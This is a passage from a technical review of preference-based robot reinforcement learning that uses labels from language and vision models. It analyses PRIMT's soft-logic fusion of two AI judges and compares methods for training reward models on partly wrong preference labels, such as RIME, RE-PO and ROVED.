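A hand that moves steadily through positions 0, 1, 2 and 3 scores 0, while a hand that pauses, as in positions 0, 1, 1 and 2, scores 1.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues sorted the pairs into 20 groups by visual difference, and separately into 20 groups by temporal difference. Each judge was generally more accurate, measured against a human expert's labels, in groups where its own kind of difference was larger. The groups contain ten pairs on average, so a measured accuracy of 70% has a standard error of about 14 percentage points, and only the overall trend is informative.

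The trend also doesn't show which judge to believe when they disagree. A pair with one success and one failure probably differs on both measures, which would make it easier for both judges. The jerkiness measure can detect hesitation, but it ignores direction and so can't detect intent. A hand moving steadily towards the handle and one moving steadily away both score 0.

### Repeated answers and confidence

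PRIMT first reduces each judge's answers to one label and a confidence:

1. A program selects frames for the image judge. It takes the first and last frames, and adds moments when the robot almost stops, when its movement changes abruptly, and when one phase of the task gives way to another. The text judge gets the full segment as lists of numbers.
2. Each judge analyses both segments, chooses "first", "second" or "undecided", then checks its choice and states its certainty from 0 to 1.
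3. PRIMT repeats the query several times, randomly shuffling the order of the segments, and takes the most common answer.
4. The confidence in that answer is the average of two numbers: the mean certainty stated by the queries that gave it, and the share of all queries that gave it.

Suppose PRIMT queries each judge five times, and the stated certainty averages 0.8 for both. The image judge answers "second" all five times, so its confidence is (0.8 + 1)/2 = 0.9. The text judge answers "first" three times out of five, so its confidence is (0.8 + 0.6)/2 = 0.7. The published formula allows different weights for stated certainty and consistency across answers, but the weights are typically equal.

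Shuffling the clips usually reveals when a judge favours one position, because its answers switch between the clips and its confidence falls. But random shuffling puts all five queries in the same order one time in 16, and a judge that always chose the first clip would then give unanimous answers. RL-SaLLM-F avoids this by always querying the model in both orders.

PRIMT still misses mistakes that a judge makes consistently. If the coordinates don't show that the gripper is on the hinge side, the text judge may call the two grips equal in all five answers, and PRIMT will treat the mistake as a confident judgement.

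### How soft logic works

Bach, Broecheler and colleagues (2015), in *Hinge-Loss Markov Random Fields and Probabilistic Soft Logic*, designed the system for large collections of linked, uncertain facts, such as who is friends with whom in a social network. Every statement has a truth value between 0 (false) and 1 (true). "The clips look different" might have a value of 0.8. The system combines statements with operations named after the Polish logician Jan Łukasiewicz:

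$$a \wedge b = \max(0,\, a+b-1), \qquad a \vee b = \min(1,\, a+b), \qquad \neg a = 1-a.$$

These stand for "and", "or" and "not", and they match ordinary logic when every value is 0 or 1. For intermediate values, "and" adds up how far each statement's value falls below 1, then subtracts the total from 1. Values of 0.9 and 0.8 fall short by 0.1 and 0.2, so they combine to 0.7. To combine $n$ statements, the formula adds their values and subtracts $n-1$.

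A rule has the form "if these conditions hold, then this conclusion holds". It is fully satisfied when the conclusion is at least as true as the combined conditions. Otherwise, the rule's distance to satisfaction is the gap between them:

$$d = \max(0,\ \text{conditions} - \text{conclusion}).$$

If the conditions have a value of 0.7 and the conclusion has a value of 0.5, the distance is 0.2. Raising the conclusion to 0.7 brings the distance to zero, where it stays if the conclusion rises further. A function with this shape, flat and then rising in a straight line, is called a hinge loss.

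Several rules may pull the same conclusion in different directions. Soft logic gives rule $j$ a weight $w_j$ and looks for the truth values that minimise the total penalty, or energy,

$$E = \sum_j w_j\, d_j^{\,p}, \qquad p = 1 \text{ or } 2.$$

The probability density of a set of truth values is proportional to $e^{-E}$, so the values with the lowest energy are the most probable. Because the energy is convex, a solver moving steadily downhill can't get stuck at a point that is only locally best, which makes the method fast for large problems. If every statement had to be completely true or false, finding the best combination would be NP-hard.

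The choice of $p$ matters when evidence conflicts. LINQS's *Rule Specification*, the documentation for the soft-logic software, recommends squared penalties for balancing conflicting rules, because unsquared penalties tend to satisfy one rule fully at the expense of the others.

### PRIMT's rules

In PRIMT, the unknowns are the truth values of the labels "first", "second" and "undecided". These values must add up to 1. Let $y_\ell$ be the value for label $\ell$, let $C_I$ and $C_T$ be the confidence of the image and text judges, and let $D_I$ and $D_T$ be the visual and temporal differences, rescaled to between 0 and 1.

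| Rule | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | If both judges choose a label and at least one is confident, use that label | $\text{agree}_\ell \wedge C_I \rightarrow y_\ell$ and $\text{agree}_\ell \wedge C_T \rightarrow y_\ell$ |
| Conflict, image judge | If the judges disagree, the image judge is confident and the clips look different, use its label | $\neg\text{agree}_\ell \wedge \text{image}_\ell \wedge C_I \wedge D_I \rightarrow y_\ell$ |
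| Conflict, text judge | If the judges disagree, the text judge is confident and the movements differ over time, use its label | $\neg\text{agree}_\ell \wedge \text{text}_\ell \wedge C_T \wedge D_T \rightarrow y_\ell$ |
| Indecision | If neither judge is confident, use "undecided" | $\neg C_I \wedge \neg C_T \rightarrow y_{\text{undecided}}$ |

The term $\text{agree}_\ell$ is 1 if both judges chose label $\ell$, $\text{image}_\ell$ is 1 if the image judge chose it, and $\text{text}_\ell$ is 1 if the text judge chose it. Each term is 0 otherwise. Wang, Zhao and colleagues don't report the weights of these rules or how they set them, although Bach and colleagues describe several ways to learn weights from examples with known answers.

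The reward model trains only on the winning label, so that label's truth value has no further effect. Undecided pairs add nothing to the loss, whereas PrefCLM would label them as ties.

The indecision rule will rarely apply, though. Its conditions have a value of $1 - C_I - C_T$, which is above zero only if the two confidences average less than 0.5. A judge whose most common answer gets two votes out of five and whose stated certainty is 0.7 still has a confidence of 0.55. Most undecided labels therefore probably come from the judges themselves answering "undecided".

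### Working through a conflict

Take the two judges from the earlier example. The image judge chose "second" with a confidence of 0.9, and the text judge chose "first" with 0.7. Suppose the visual difference is 0.8 and the temporal difference is 0.6. The conditions of the two conflict rules then have these values:

$$\text{second: } 1+1+0.9+0.8-3 = 0.7, \qquad \text{first: } 1+1+0.7+0.6-3 = 0.3.$$

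The indecision rule has a value of 0. Only a split of 0.7 for "second" and 0.3 for "first" satisfies every rule, so PRIMT labels the second segment as better, whatever the weights are.

This example works out neatly because the two values add up to exactly 1. The table compares it with two other conflicts, one where the values add up to less than 1 and one where they add up to more.

| Image judge: confidence, difference | Text judge: confidence, difference | Support for "second" | Support for "first" | Truth value of "second" at the lowest energy |
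|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.8 | 0.7, 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 0.8, 0.6 | 0.7, 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | Anything from 0.4 to 0.8 |
| 0.95, 0.95 | 0.9, 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.65 with squared penalties, or anything from 0.4 to 0.9 without squaring, if weights are equal |

In the middle row, the rules require at least 0.4 for "second" and at least 0.2 for "first". They don't determine how the remaining 0.4 is split, so the result depends on where the solver stops. If the whole remainder goes to "first", the text judge wins by 0.6 to 0.4, even though the image judge has twice as much support. A judge is certain to win such a conflict only if its support exceeds 0.5, which requires its confidence and its difference measure to add up to more than 1.5.

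The last row has the same numbers as an example that Bach and colleagues use to argue for squared penalties. Without squaring, the rule with the larger weight would also determine the result by itself. If that were the text judge's rule, "first" would get 0.6 and win despite its weaker support. PRIMT's formula permits both squared and unsquared penalties.

Soft-logic programs often include a weak default rule that every conclusion is false, which LINQS describes as the most common kind of prior. PRIMT's published rules don't include one. If a squared default rule with very low weight were added, "second" in the middle row would get about 0.4 and the other labels about 0.3 each, so the better-supported label would be chosen.

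With that default, squared penalties and equal weights, PRIMT would resolve a conflict by following the judge with the larger sum of confidence and difference, as long as that sum was above 1.33. A one-line program could make the same choice. Soft logic is most useful when thousands of unknowns depend on one another, but PRIMT solves for only three numbers at a time.

The sum also doesn't measure accuracy. A visual difference of 0.8 doesn't mean that the image judge is right 80% of the time, and the rules don't make it comparable with a temporal difference of 0.8. Researchers could use the 200 expert labels to estimate how often each judge is right at a given confidence and difference, and then weight the votes by log-odds as described earlier, although 200 pairs would give only rough estimates.

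### Details of the published formulas

The appendix to *PRIMT* works through a conflict rule with three conditions: the image judge chose the label, it is confident, and the clips look different. The calculation adds the three values and subtracts 3, whereas standard soft logic, as Bach and colleagues define it, subtracts 2. Each value is between 0 and 1, so subtracting 3 could never give a result above zero, and the rule would never affect the label.

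This is probably a slip in the example. The full rule has a fourth condition, that the judges disagree, and subtracting 3 is correct for four conditions. If the program ignored both conflict rules, it would resolve conflicts arbitrarily, and it would be hard to explain why removing the soft-logic stage made the robots perform much worse. The published loss function contains another apparent slip. It pairs each label with the predicted probability that the other segment is better, which would train a reward that ranks segments backwards.

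The way PRIMT rescales its two difference measures is more troubling. It uses the sigmoid function, $1/(1+e^{-x})$, which equals 0.5 when $x$ is 0. Both measures are distances, so $x$ is never negative and the result is never below 0.5. Two identical sets of images therefore have a "visual difference" of 0.5. An image judge with a confidence of 0.9 would have support of 0.4 on such a pair, more than the text judge's 0.3 in the worked example, even though the images contain no evidence for either segment.

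The units of distance also matter, because the sigmoid turns a distance of 0.1 into 0.52, 1 into 0.73 and 3 into 0.95. The jerkiness measure adds up changes in all the recorded quantities, so a robot with more joints will tend to have larger temporal differences, which give its text judge more influence. Subtracting a typical distance for the task and dividing by the usual spread before applying the sigmoid would fix both problems.

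### Trajectories written by the language model

PRIMT also uses the language model to create training data in two ways. First, before training starts, the model writes a plan for the task and turns it into code. Running the code from different starting positions and with different settings produces 200 trajectories for the training store. Some complete the task, and others attempt it but fail, for example by reaching for the button and missing. Comparing either kind with random movement is easier than comparing two random attempts.

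PRIMT sends these trajectories to the two judges like any other segment, while RL-SaLLM-F assumes that its own are better than the robot's. Running code also avoids the jumps and distortions that can occur when a model writes coordinates directly.

PRIMT creates the other kind of trajectory during training. Once the judges clearly prefer a segment, the language model looks for the steps that made it better and creates up to five altered copies of the segment. In each copy, it edits one of those steps to make the segment worse, for instance by adding a hesitation before the robot grasps a cube. If the text judge agrees that a copy is worse, PRIMT trains the reward model to prefer the original.

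An ordinary preference label covers a whole segment of 100 steps, so it doesn't identify the step that made the difference. Comparing the segment with an edited copy makes this clear, because almost everything except the edited steps is the same. PRIMT therefore adds a loss that pushes the original's reward above the copy's at the edited steps and keeps the two equal elsewhere.

### Results on eight simulated tasks

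Wang, Zhao and colleagues tested PRIMT on two movement tasks and six robot-arm tasks. In the movement tasks, a one-legged hopper had to stand and a two-legged walker had to walk. In the others, the arm had to press a button, open a door, sweep an object into a hole, pick up a household object, stack a cube or insert a peg. They averaged each result over five runs. All the AI-labelled methods used GPT-4o and the PEBBLE training loop, with up to 20,000 labels. RL-VLM-F and RL-SaLLM-F also received the same prompts and kind of segment data as PRIMT's judges.

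PRIMT outperformed RL-VLM-F, RL-SaLLM-F and PrefCLM on all eight tasks. It did nearly as well as agents trained on a scripted teacher's perfect labels, and beat them on the sweeping and peg tasks. Agents trained directly on the benchmarks' true rewards did best, with PRIMT 1.9% to 17.3% behind them.

PRIMT's robots had the extra loss and the trajectories invented by the language model, both of which the scripted teacher's robots lacked. So matching the scripted teacher doesn't mean that PRIMT's labels were nearly perfect, and PRIMT's faster start on most tasks isn't evidence that its labels were better. A fairer comparison would give the scripted teacher's robots the same trajectories.

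In another test, GPT-4o received the images and the numbers in a single prompt. This simpler method performed poorly, which Wang, Zhao and colleagues attribute to information overload. The method also lacked PRIMT's invented trajectories, so its gap to PRIMT has more than one cause. Newer models may handle both inputs better than GPT-4o, but *RoboReward* (2026) found that VLMs at the time were still far worse at rewarding robot performance than at comparable work on images or text.

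### How much of the gain comes from fusion?

Wang, Zhao and colleagues removed parts of PRIMT one at a time on the door and household-object tasks.

| Removed part | Effect on the robot |
|---|---|
| Repeated queries and voting | Clearly worse |
| Soft logic, replaced by the label of the more confident judge | Much worse |
| Trajectories written before training | Slower start, similar final performance |
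| Edited copies | Clearly worse final performance |
| Extra loss for edited copies | Clearly worse final performance |

Both fusion stages therefore helped when the rest of PRIMT was in place. The large effect of soft logic is surprising, because in a conflict the difference measures are almost all it adds to the two confidences. This may be because the judges' confidences aren't comparable. If the text judge is usually more confident, choosing the more confident judge means following the text judge in most conflicts, even when it is wrong. A test that simply added each judge's confidence to its difference measure would separate the benefit of soft logic from the benefit of the difference measures.

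No run tested fusion without any invented trajectories, so the effect of fusion alone is unknown. The two may also interact. When a label is wrong, the language model looks for steps that explain a false preference, and may edit steps that had nothing to do with the quality of the attempt. These edits may cause part of the harm from removing soft logic.

The shares of correct, wrong and undecided labels are more direct evidence. Judged by the benchmark rewards, PRIMT produced more correct labels than RL-VLM-F or the versions of PRIMT without one of the fusion stages. It also left fewer pairs undecided than RL-VLM-F or the version without trajectories written before training. This fits the idea that fusion improves the choice between segments and that those trajectories make the segments easier to tell apart.

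However, each version labelled pairs from its own training runs. A robot that learns faster produces attempts that are easier to judge, so, as with RL-SaLLM-F, better labels can be a result of better performance as well as a cause. Wang, Zhao and colleagues could have compared the fused labels fairly with each judge's own on the 200 expert-labelled pairs, but they report only the separate judges' results on those pairs.

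They also compared the learned rewards with the true ones using $R^2$. A value of 1 means a perfect match, 0 means no better than always predicting the average reward, and a negative value means worse. The table gives the results for five tasks.

| Task | PRIMT | Without the extra loss | Without edited copies | RL-VLM-F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a peg | 0.56 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.37 |
| Pick up an object | 0.84 | 0.01 | 0.34 | −0.05 |
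| Stack a cube | 0.78 | −1.31 | −2.28 | −1.50 |
| Press a button | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.53 | −0.61 |
| Open a door | 0.64 | −1.19 | 0.15 | −4.72 |

The version of PRIMT without edited copies still has both fusion stages, so it is the closest available test of fusion. It matched the true reward better than RL-VLM-F on three tasks and worse on two. Adding edited copies and their loss improved the match on all five, by between 0.33 and 3.06. Much of PRIMT's advantage in reward quality seems to come from the edited copies, but adding them without the extra loss made the reward less accurate on the object and door tasks.

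Even the comparison with RL-VLM-F reflects a difference in inputs as well as labels. RL-VLM-F's reward network learns from images, while PRIMT's learns from the robot's recorded state. The benchmark calculates its reward from that state, so the reward is easier to predict from the state than from images. A low $R^2$ also doesn't always mean bad behaviour, because adding a constant to every reward can make $R^2$ negative without changing which of two equally long attempts has the higher return.

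### Two arms, a real robot and the bill

In a preliminary test on a harder simulated task, two robot arms had to work together to put a peg into a hole. PRIMT finished training with a success rate of 64%, compared with 33% for RL-VLM-F and 78% for the scripted teacher, which gives perfect labels. PRIMT nearly tied with the scripted teacher on other tasks, but the 14-point gap here suggests that those results may not carry over to harder ones.

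Wang, Zhao and colleagues also trained policies in simulation and transferred them to a real Kinova Jaco arm. For safety, the robot discarded any action that turned or accelerated too sharply. PRIMT's policy lifted a block in 7 of 10 trials, compared with 4 of 10 for the policy trained with PrefCLM. It stacked one block on another in 6 of 10, compared with 2 of 10. If the two policies were equally good, gaps at least this large would occur about 37% of the time for lifting and 17% for stacking, so neither gap alone is strong evidence that PRIMT's policy is better. The trials also don't test how well the judges can label real camera images, because the judges had compared only simulated attempts.

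The models' fees and training time were higher than for the single-judge methods.

| Method | Model fees: button, door and sweeping tasks | Model fees: object, cube and peg tasks | Model fees: hopper and walker | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL-VLM-F | $84 | $57 | $84 | 4.3 to 5.1 hours |
| RL-SaLLM-F | $83 | $55 | $90 | 5.2 to 5.6 hours |
| PRIMT | $120 | $80 | $124 | 6.8 to 7.6 hours |

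These fees are far above the $2.19 that Tu and colleagues reported for one run of RL-SaLLM-F, mainly because that run used the cheaper GPT-4o-mini and at most 2,000 queries. Switching PRIMT to GPT-4o-mini cut its cost by 94%, to roughly $7 for a task like opening a door. Performance fell by 16% to 26% on the door and peg tasks, a smaller drop than the best competing method had.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues estimate that 20,000 human labels would cost $1,000 to $2,000, at 5 to 10 cents each. In a conference talk on *PRIMT*, Wang said about 10,000 human comparisons would take 84 hours, or about 30 seconds each. At that speed, the assumed price works out to $6 to $12 an hour.

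The saving may be smaller than these figures suggest. PRIMT queries both judges repeatedly, yet on the button, door and sweeping tasks it cost less than RL-VLM-F and RL-SaLLM-F combined. It may have labelled fewer than 20,000 pairs, in which case human labels for the same pairs would also have cost less.

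## 2024 to 2026: training on labels known to be partly wrong

PrefCLM and PRIMT are designed to improve the labels before the reward model learns from them, but some labels are still wrong. Other methods change the training so that wrong labels do less harm. Most of them need only one label per pair, which takes less computation than querying a panel of models, but they need another way to tell which labels are wrong.

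### RIME: checking labels against the reward model

Neural networks tend to learn patterns shared by many examples before they memorise the exceptions. RIME, which Cheng and colleagues built on PEBBLE, uses this to find wrong labels. If a partly trained reward model gives a label a very low probability, that label is probably one of the exceptions.

The loss on a label is $-\ln P$, where $P$ is the probability that the reward model gives to the labelled answer. Suppose the loss on every correct label is at most $\rho$. The model then gives each correct answer a probability of at least $e^{-\rho}$, which leaves at most $1-e^{-\rho}$ for the opposite answer. A flipped label names that opposite answer, so its loss is at least

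$$-\ln(1-e^{-\rho}) \approx -\ln\rho + \frac{\rho}{2}.$$

If $\rho$ is 0.2, correct labels have losses of up to 0.2 and flipped labels have losses of at least 1.71, so any threshold between the two separates them. The gap closes when $\rho$ reaches $\ln 2 = 0.69$, the loss on a pair when the model gives each option a probability of 0.5. Above that, the two ranges overlap, and no threshold is guaranteed to separate them.

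Nobody knows the true $\rho$, so RIME substitutes the largest loss among the labels it used in the previous round. Whenever new labels arrive, it sorts all the labels collected so far:

1. It keeps a label if its loss is below $-\ln\rho + \rho/2 + \beta s$. Here $s$ is the standard deviation of the losses, and $\beta$ falls from 3 to 1 during training, which makes the filter lenient at first.
2. It flips a label if its loss is above $3\ln 10 = 6.9$, which means that the model gives the labelled answer less than a one in a thousand chance.
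3. It leaves the labels in between out of training until the next round.

With $\rho = 0.2$ and $s = 0.5$, the limit for keeping a label falls from 3.2 to 2.2. RIME would at first leave out only labels with a predicted probability below 4%, and later those below 11%.

An untrained reward model is bad at identifying wrong labels, so RIME first trains it to predict the exploration reward during PEBBLE's exploration phase. This reward is unrelated to the task, but the early training also prevents a sharp drop in performance when the robot switches to the learned reward. With 30% of labels flipped, a two-legged walker's return was 431 with plain PEBBLE, 483 with only the early training added, 457 with only the label filter added, and 741 with both.

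RIME still needs more labels when more of them are wrong. With 30% of labels flipped, the robot arm pressed the button in 38.8% of attempts after training on 10,000 labels and 80.0% after 20,000. Cheng and colleagues also tested RIME on the five students' noisy backflip labels. After 100 labels, RIME's hopper could do several backflips in a row and did much better than PEBBLE's.

### When the wrong labels agree with each other

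RIME handles random flips well because each wrong label contradicts many correct labels on similar pairs. The hidden latch is harder because most labels on those pairs are wrong, and the reward model learns to give the correct answer a probability of only 0.32. A correct label then has a loss of 1.14 and a wrong one only 0.39, so the filter is more likely to remove the correct label. Each removal makes the model more confident in the wrong ranking, and RIME may eventually flip the correct labels that remain. In January 2026, Li and colleagues tested RIME on errors that depend on the clips' content.

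In *Preference VLM*, Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues (2025) found a similar problem with real AI labels. Their labels came from LIV, an embedding model like CLIP that scores how well an image matches a text description. Applying RIME's filter to these labels, without any human labels, did not significantly improve the robots' success rates. Ghosh and colleagues concluded that the reward model had learned from unreliable labels and that filtering by its losses amplified the errors.

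Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, designed a newer filter, SelectiveRM, that also uses similar items. It is for ratings of single chatbot answers, some of which are harder to rate than others. SelectiveRM matches ratings to predicted scores, with a larger penalty if the rated and scored answers differ in meaning or the rating differs from the score. It has to match only a fixed share of the ratings and drops the rest from training. The best share is roughly one minus the error rate, which the user has to estimate.

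Pan and colleagues flipped labels in three datasets and measured how well the learned rewards matched the original ones. SelectiveRM raised $R^2$ from 0.09 to 0.31 on one dataset, 0.40 to 0.46 on another and 0.64 to 0.77 on the third. It beat 15 other methods for handling noise, but its lead over the best of them was at most 0.03. Pan and colleagues warn that it may fail when errors form a systematic pattern of their own. Clips with a hidden latch look alike and mostly have the same wrong label, so comparing them wouldn't reveal the mistake.

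### Limiting how hard one label can pull

Under cross-entropy, a wrong label produces the largest gradient when the reward model gives it the lowest probability. In the earlier example with a predicted gap of 2, the gradient with respect to the gap has a magnitude of 0.88 for the wrong label and 0.12 for the correct one.

Mean absolute error uses the distance $|y-P|$ itself as the loss. Its pull on the gap is $P(1-P)$, whichever clip the label names.

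| Predicted gap | Cross-entropy: wrong label | Cross-entropy: correct label | Mean absolute error: either label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 0.007 |

Under mean absolute error, one wrong label cancels only one correct label. If most labels on such pairs are correct, the reward gap keeps growing in the right direction, whereas under cross-entropy it stops once the predicted probability matches the share of labels. Mean absolute error therefore protects the ranking from random flips, but it loses information about how much better one clip is. It pushes the prediction towards certainty even when labellers split 60 to 40, though more slowly than when they split 95 to 5.

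Mean absolute error also makes the model slow to correct its own mistakes. If the model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.01, a correct label produces a gradient on the reward gap of size 0.99 under cross-entropy but only 0.01 under mean absolute error. When most labels on a type of pair are wrong, as with the hidden latch, the reward gap grows in the wrong direction.

Cheng and colleagues compared several of these approaches with 30% of labels flipped.

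| Training method | Two-legged walker, return | Four-legged walker, return | Button, success | Hammer, success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEBBLE with cross-entropy | 431 | 125 | 22% | 9% |
| Label smoothing | 425 | 117 | 28% | 4% |
| Mean absolute error | 453 | 246 | 71% | 18% |
| Dropping up to 30% of labels, those with the highest losses | 572 | 295 | 74% | 38% |
| RIME | 741 | 301 | 80% | 59% |

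Label smoothing replaces labels of 1 and 0 with 0.95 and 0.05. In the example with a gap of 2, this reduces the wrong label's pull only from 0.88 to 0.83 and also reduces the correct label's pull from 0.12 to 0.07. Unsurprisingly, it didn't help. Dropping the labels with the highest losses did nearly as well as RIME on two tasks, but its 30% limit matched the true error rate, which would normally be unknown. The results also varied a lot between runs, with standard deviations for RIME of 28 percentage points on the button task and 42 on the hammer task.

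Luu, Lee and colleagues (2025) tried mean absolute error on real VLM feedback in *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models*. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro rated one segment at a time, for example as bad, average or good. Most early segments were rated bad, so their method, ERL-VLM, also ensured that every training batch included examples of each rating. Mean absolute error improved the original rating method more than balancing the batches did on three robot-arm tasks, and label smoothing again didn't help.

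These results are for ratings, and the benefit may be smaller for a VLM's comparisons. RL-VLM-F already discards pairs the VLM is undecided about, which may leave less random noise to remove. Mean absolute error also can't correct mistakes that the VLM makes consistently.

*Similarity as Reward Alignment* puts all the winning clips in one set and all the losing clips in another, instead of fitting individual pairs, and trains a network to summarise each set. The reward for new behaviour is its similarity to the summary of the winners, which a few misplaced clips should barely change. On fixed datasets with human labels, returns stayed stable when up to 20% of labels were flipped, while competing methods' returns fell by as much as 73% on some datasets. With 40% flipped, every method got worse. A drawback of separating the pairs is that a good clip that lost to an even better one goes into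 the losing set.

### RE-PO: estimating reliability during training

RIME either uses a label or leaves it out. *RE-PO* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) instead estimates the probability that each label is correct and the reliability of each labeller. It uses EM, as Dawid and Skene did, but checks each label against the model being trained instead of against other labellers, so one label per pair is enough.

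Let $p$ be the probability that the current model gives to the labelled answer, and let $\eta$ be the labeller's estimated reliability. The probability that the label is correct is

$$w = \frac{p\,\eta}{p\,\eta + (1-p)(1-\eta)}.$$

This is the same as multiplying the odds from two independent voters, one of which is the model. Suppose a labeller with a reliability of 80% (odds of 4 to 1) chooses an answer that the model gives a 10% chance (1 to 9). The combined odds are 4 to 9, so $w = 0.31$. The model then trains on the pair with $y = 0.31$, which favours the answer the labeller rejected. The labeller's new reliability is the average $w$ of all their labels, and the cycle repeats.

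Cao and colleagues proved that these estimates converge on the labeller's true reliability if the model's probabilities match the true preferences and aren't all 50%. If they were all 50%, $w$ would equal $\eta$ and the estimate would never change. For example, suppose the model correctly gives one answer in every pair a 90% chance of being preferred, and the labeller's true reliability is 70%. The labeller then chooses that answer in 66% of pairs. If the first estimate is 90%, the next three are 82%, 76% and 73%, and later ones approach 70%.

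The first condition is much harder to meet. If the model gave that 90% to the wrong answer on every pair, the same labeller would agree with the model on only 34% of pairs. RE-PO's estimate of the labeller's reliability would settle at 30%, so it would treat the labeller's choices as evidence for the opposite answers. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that a badly misaligned starting model could make the method fail. They started from language models that already followed instructions well. A robot's reward model starts with no knowledge of the task, so RE-PO would probably need some trusted labels first.

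In tests with randomly flipped labels, the estimated reliabilities closely followed the true ones. Cao and colleagues then added RE-PO to four methods that train a language model directly on preference labels, without a reward model, and tried each on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. They evaluated the results with AlpacaEval 2, in which another AI model compares each answer with a reference answer. RE-PO raised the length-corrected win rate in all eight combinations of method and model, by 1.3 to 7.0 percentage points. Label smoothing did better than RE-PO in two of the eight.

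The largest gain in win rate, from 28.5% to 35.5%, depended on the settings. Changing either the initial reliability or how fast it was updated reduced the win rate to between 30.1% and 33.4%. The datasets in these tests didn't record who gave each label, so RE-PO estimated one reliability for all the labels.

A separate test used labels from 227 identified people. RE-PO raised Llama's win rate from 36.7% to 41.1% and Mistral's from 28.8% to 31.8%. It estimated that most people were highly reliable and a minority much less so. Some of that minority may just have had different tastes, like the crowd members who wanted the hopper to jump higher. Cao and colleagues didn't compare separate reliability estimates for each person with a single shared estimate on this dataset, so it is unclear how much knowing who gave each label helped.

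*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues) describes a related method that estimates reliability from several people's labels and gives more weight to pairs they agree on. The method presumably also gives more weight to mistakes they share.

### Simple rules as labellers

When a few pairs have trusted labels and many have none, hand-written rules can label the rest. *Reward Modeling with Weak Supervision for Language Models* (Hauptvogel, Ostendorff and colleagues, 2024) used rules that labelled a chatbot answer as better if it was longer, harder to read, more positive or less varied in vocabulary. Other rules counted numbers or looked for particular phrases. A rule could leave a pair unlabelled, for instance when the two answers were almost equally long. Snorkel, a system for combining noisy rules, then learned how much weight to give each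 rule and produced a probability that each answer was the better one.

On a large set of human preferences about helpful and harmless answers, the length rule labeled 89% of pairs but was right on only 52% of those. A rule against offensive words was right 60% of the time but applied to only 1.3% of pairs. Snorkel's combined labels were 53% accurate on new pairs, barely better than chance. On two versions of a dataset with AI preferences, they were 57% and 64% accurate.

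The combined labels weren't always more accurate than the best single rule. On the version with 64% accuracy, the length rule labeled 95.1% of the calibration pairs and was right on 67.4% of those it labeled. Random guesses on the rest would have brought its overall accuracy to 66.6%, compared with 66.0% for the combined labels. The rules overlap, because a longer answer usually contains more numbers and repeats more words, so several votes may reflect length alone. Simple rules also can't check whether an answer is true. When a user asked what year Nebraska joined the union, Snorkel ranked "What year?" above the correct answer, "1867".

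Hauptvogel and colleagues added the labels with the highest confidence to the trusted ones and trained a reward model on both. With 2,419 trusted AI preferences, adding 1,890 rule-based labels raised the reward model's F1 score, a measure of accuracy, from about 61% to 63%, but adding 21,242 lowered it to 59%. With 7,236 or more trusted human preferences, rule-based labels didn't help.

The largest gain, from 71% to 78%, came when Hauptvogel and colleagues generated about 24,200 new pairs, labelled them with the rules and added the 16,522 labels with the highest confidence. The true gain is probably smaller, because they used only 386 evaluation pairs and picked the best result after trying many amounts of added data.

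The trusted labels are needed to choose the rules as well as to weight them. Harmful words were more common in rejected answers in the human dataset but in preferred answers in the AI datasets, so a rule based on one type of dataset could predict the opposite of the labelled preferences in the other.

### Paying for a better label only when needed

*Preference VLM* and its successor, *Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL* (Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues, 2026), combine labels from LIV with a limited number of more expensive labels. Both produce the LIV labels by adding up LIV's scores for the images in each segment. The first paper's method, PrefVLM, gets the more expensive labels from people, while the second's, ROVED, can get them from people or a large VLM. ROVED produces a LIV label in under 0.009 seconds, while a query to a large VLM takes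 about 5 seconds.

Both methods sort the cheap labels with RIME's two thresholds. They keep labels with a low loss, flip those with a very high loss, and request costly labels for a random selection of the pairs in between. ROVED starts with 250 costly labels. Every 3,000 steps, it draws 128 new pairs and requests at most 32 more costly labels, until the budget runs out.

The pairs in between are mostly ones on which the reward model strongly disagrees with the cheap label. With the limits from the earlier example, 2.2 and 6.9, it gives that label a probability between 0.1% and 11%. A pair for which the reward model gives both labels equal probability has a loss of 0.69, so it keeps its cheap label. The costly labels therefore settle strong disagreements between the two models, and a pair on which both make the same mistake never qualifies for checking. Spending part of the budget on randomly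 chosen pairs could catch some of these shared mistakes.

The costly labels also improve LIV's labels. LIV itself stays fixed, but two small networks learn to adjust its representations of the images and the task description so that its scores match the costly labels. The adjusted model also learns, without labels, to predict the robot's action between two consecutive images. This makes it more sensitive to small arm movements that matter for the task.

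Ghosh and colleagues tested PrefVLM on five simulated tasks with doors, drawers and windows. It performed as well with 1,000 human labels as PEBBLE did with 2,000. Ghosh and colleagues then tested ROVED on eight tasks, with a different budget for each.

| Task | Costly labels saved by ROVED compared with PEBBLE |
|---|---|
| Most door, drawer and window tasks | 50% |
| Press a button | 63.5% |
| Sweep an object into a hole | 66.6% |
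| Open a drawer | 80% |

ROVED also reused adapted labellers on new tasks, going from opening a door to opening a drawer, and from closing a window to opening one. On the new tasks, it needed 75% to 90% fewer costly labels than PEBBLE, in the best case 2,500 instead of 25,000. These figures exclude the labels used on the first tasks.

With Gemini 1.5 Pro as the costly labeller, ROVED did at least as well with 10,000 queries as RL-VLM-F did with 20,000. At 5 seconds per query, that saves about 14 hours. The comparison covered only a subset of the tasks because of the cost.

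Choosing which pairs to check explains only part of the saving. When ROVED bought labels for random pairs, it did worse than the full method but could still beat PEBBLE with the same number of costly labels. Adapting the cheap labeller also mattered. Without this adaptation, or without training to predict actions, success rose at first and then fell as the robot's behaviour changed.

### What each method needs

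| Method | Trusted labels | Labellers per pair | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| RIME | None | One | Errors scattered among mostly correct labels |
| Mean absolute error | None | One | Most labels correct on every type of pair |
| RE-PO | None | One | A starting model that is already mostly right |
| Snorkel with hand-written rules | About 1,000 or more in the tests | Several rules | Rules that predict the preference |
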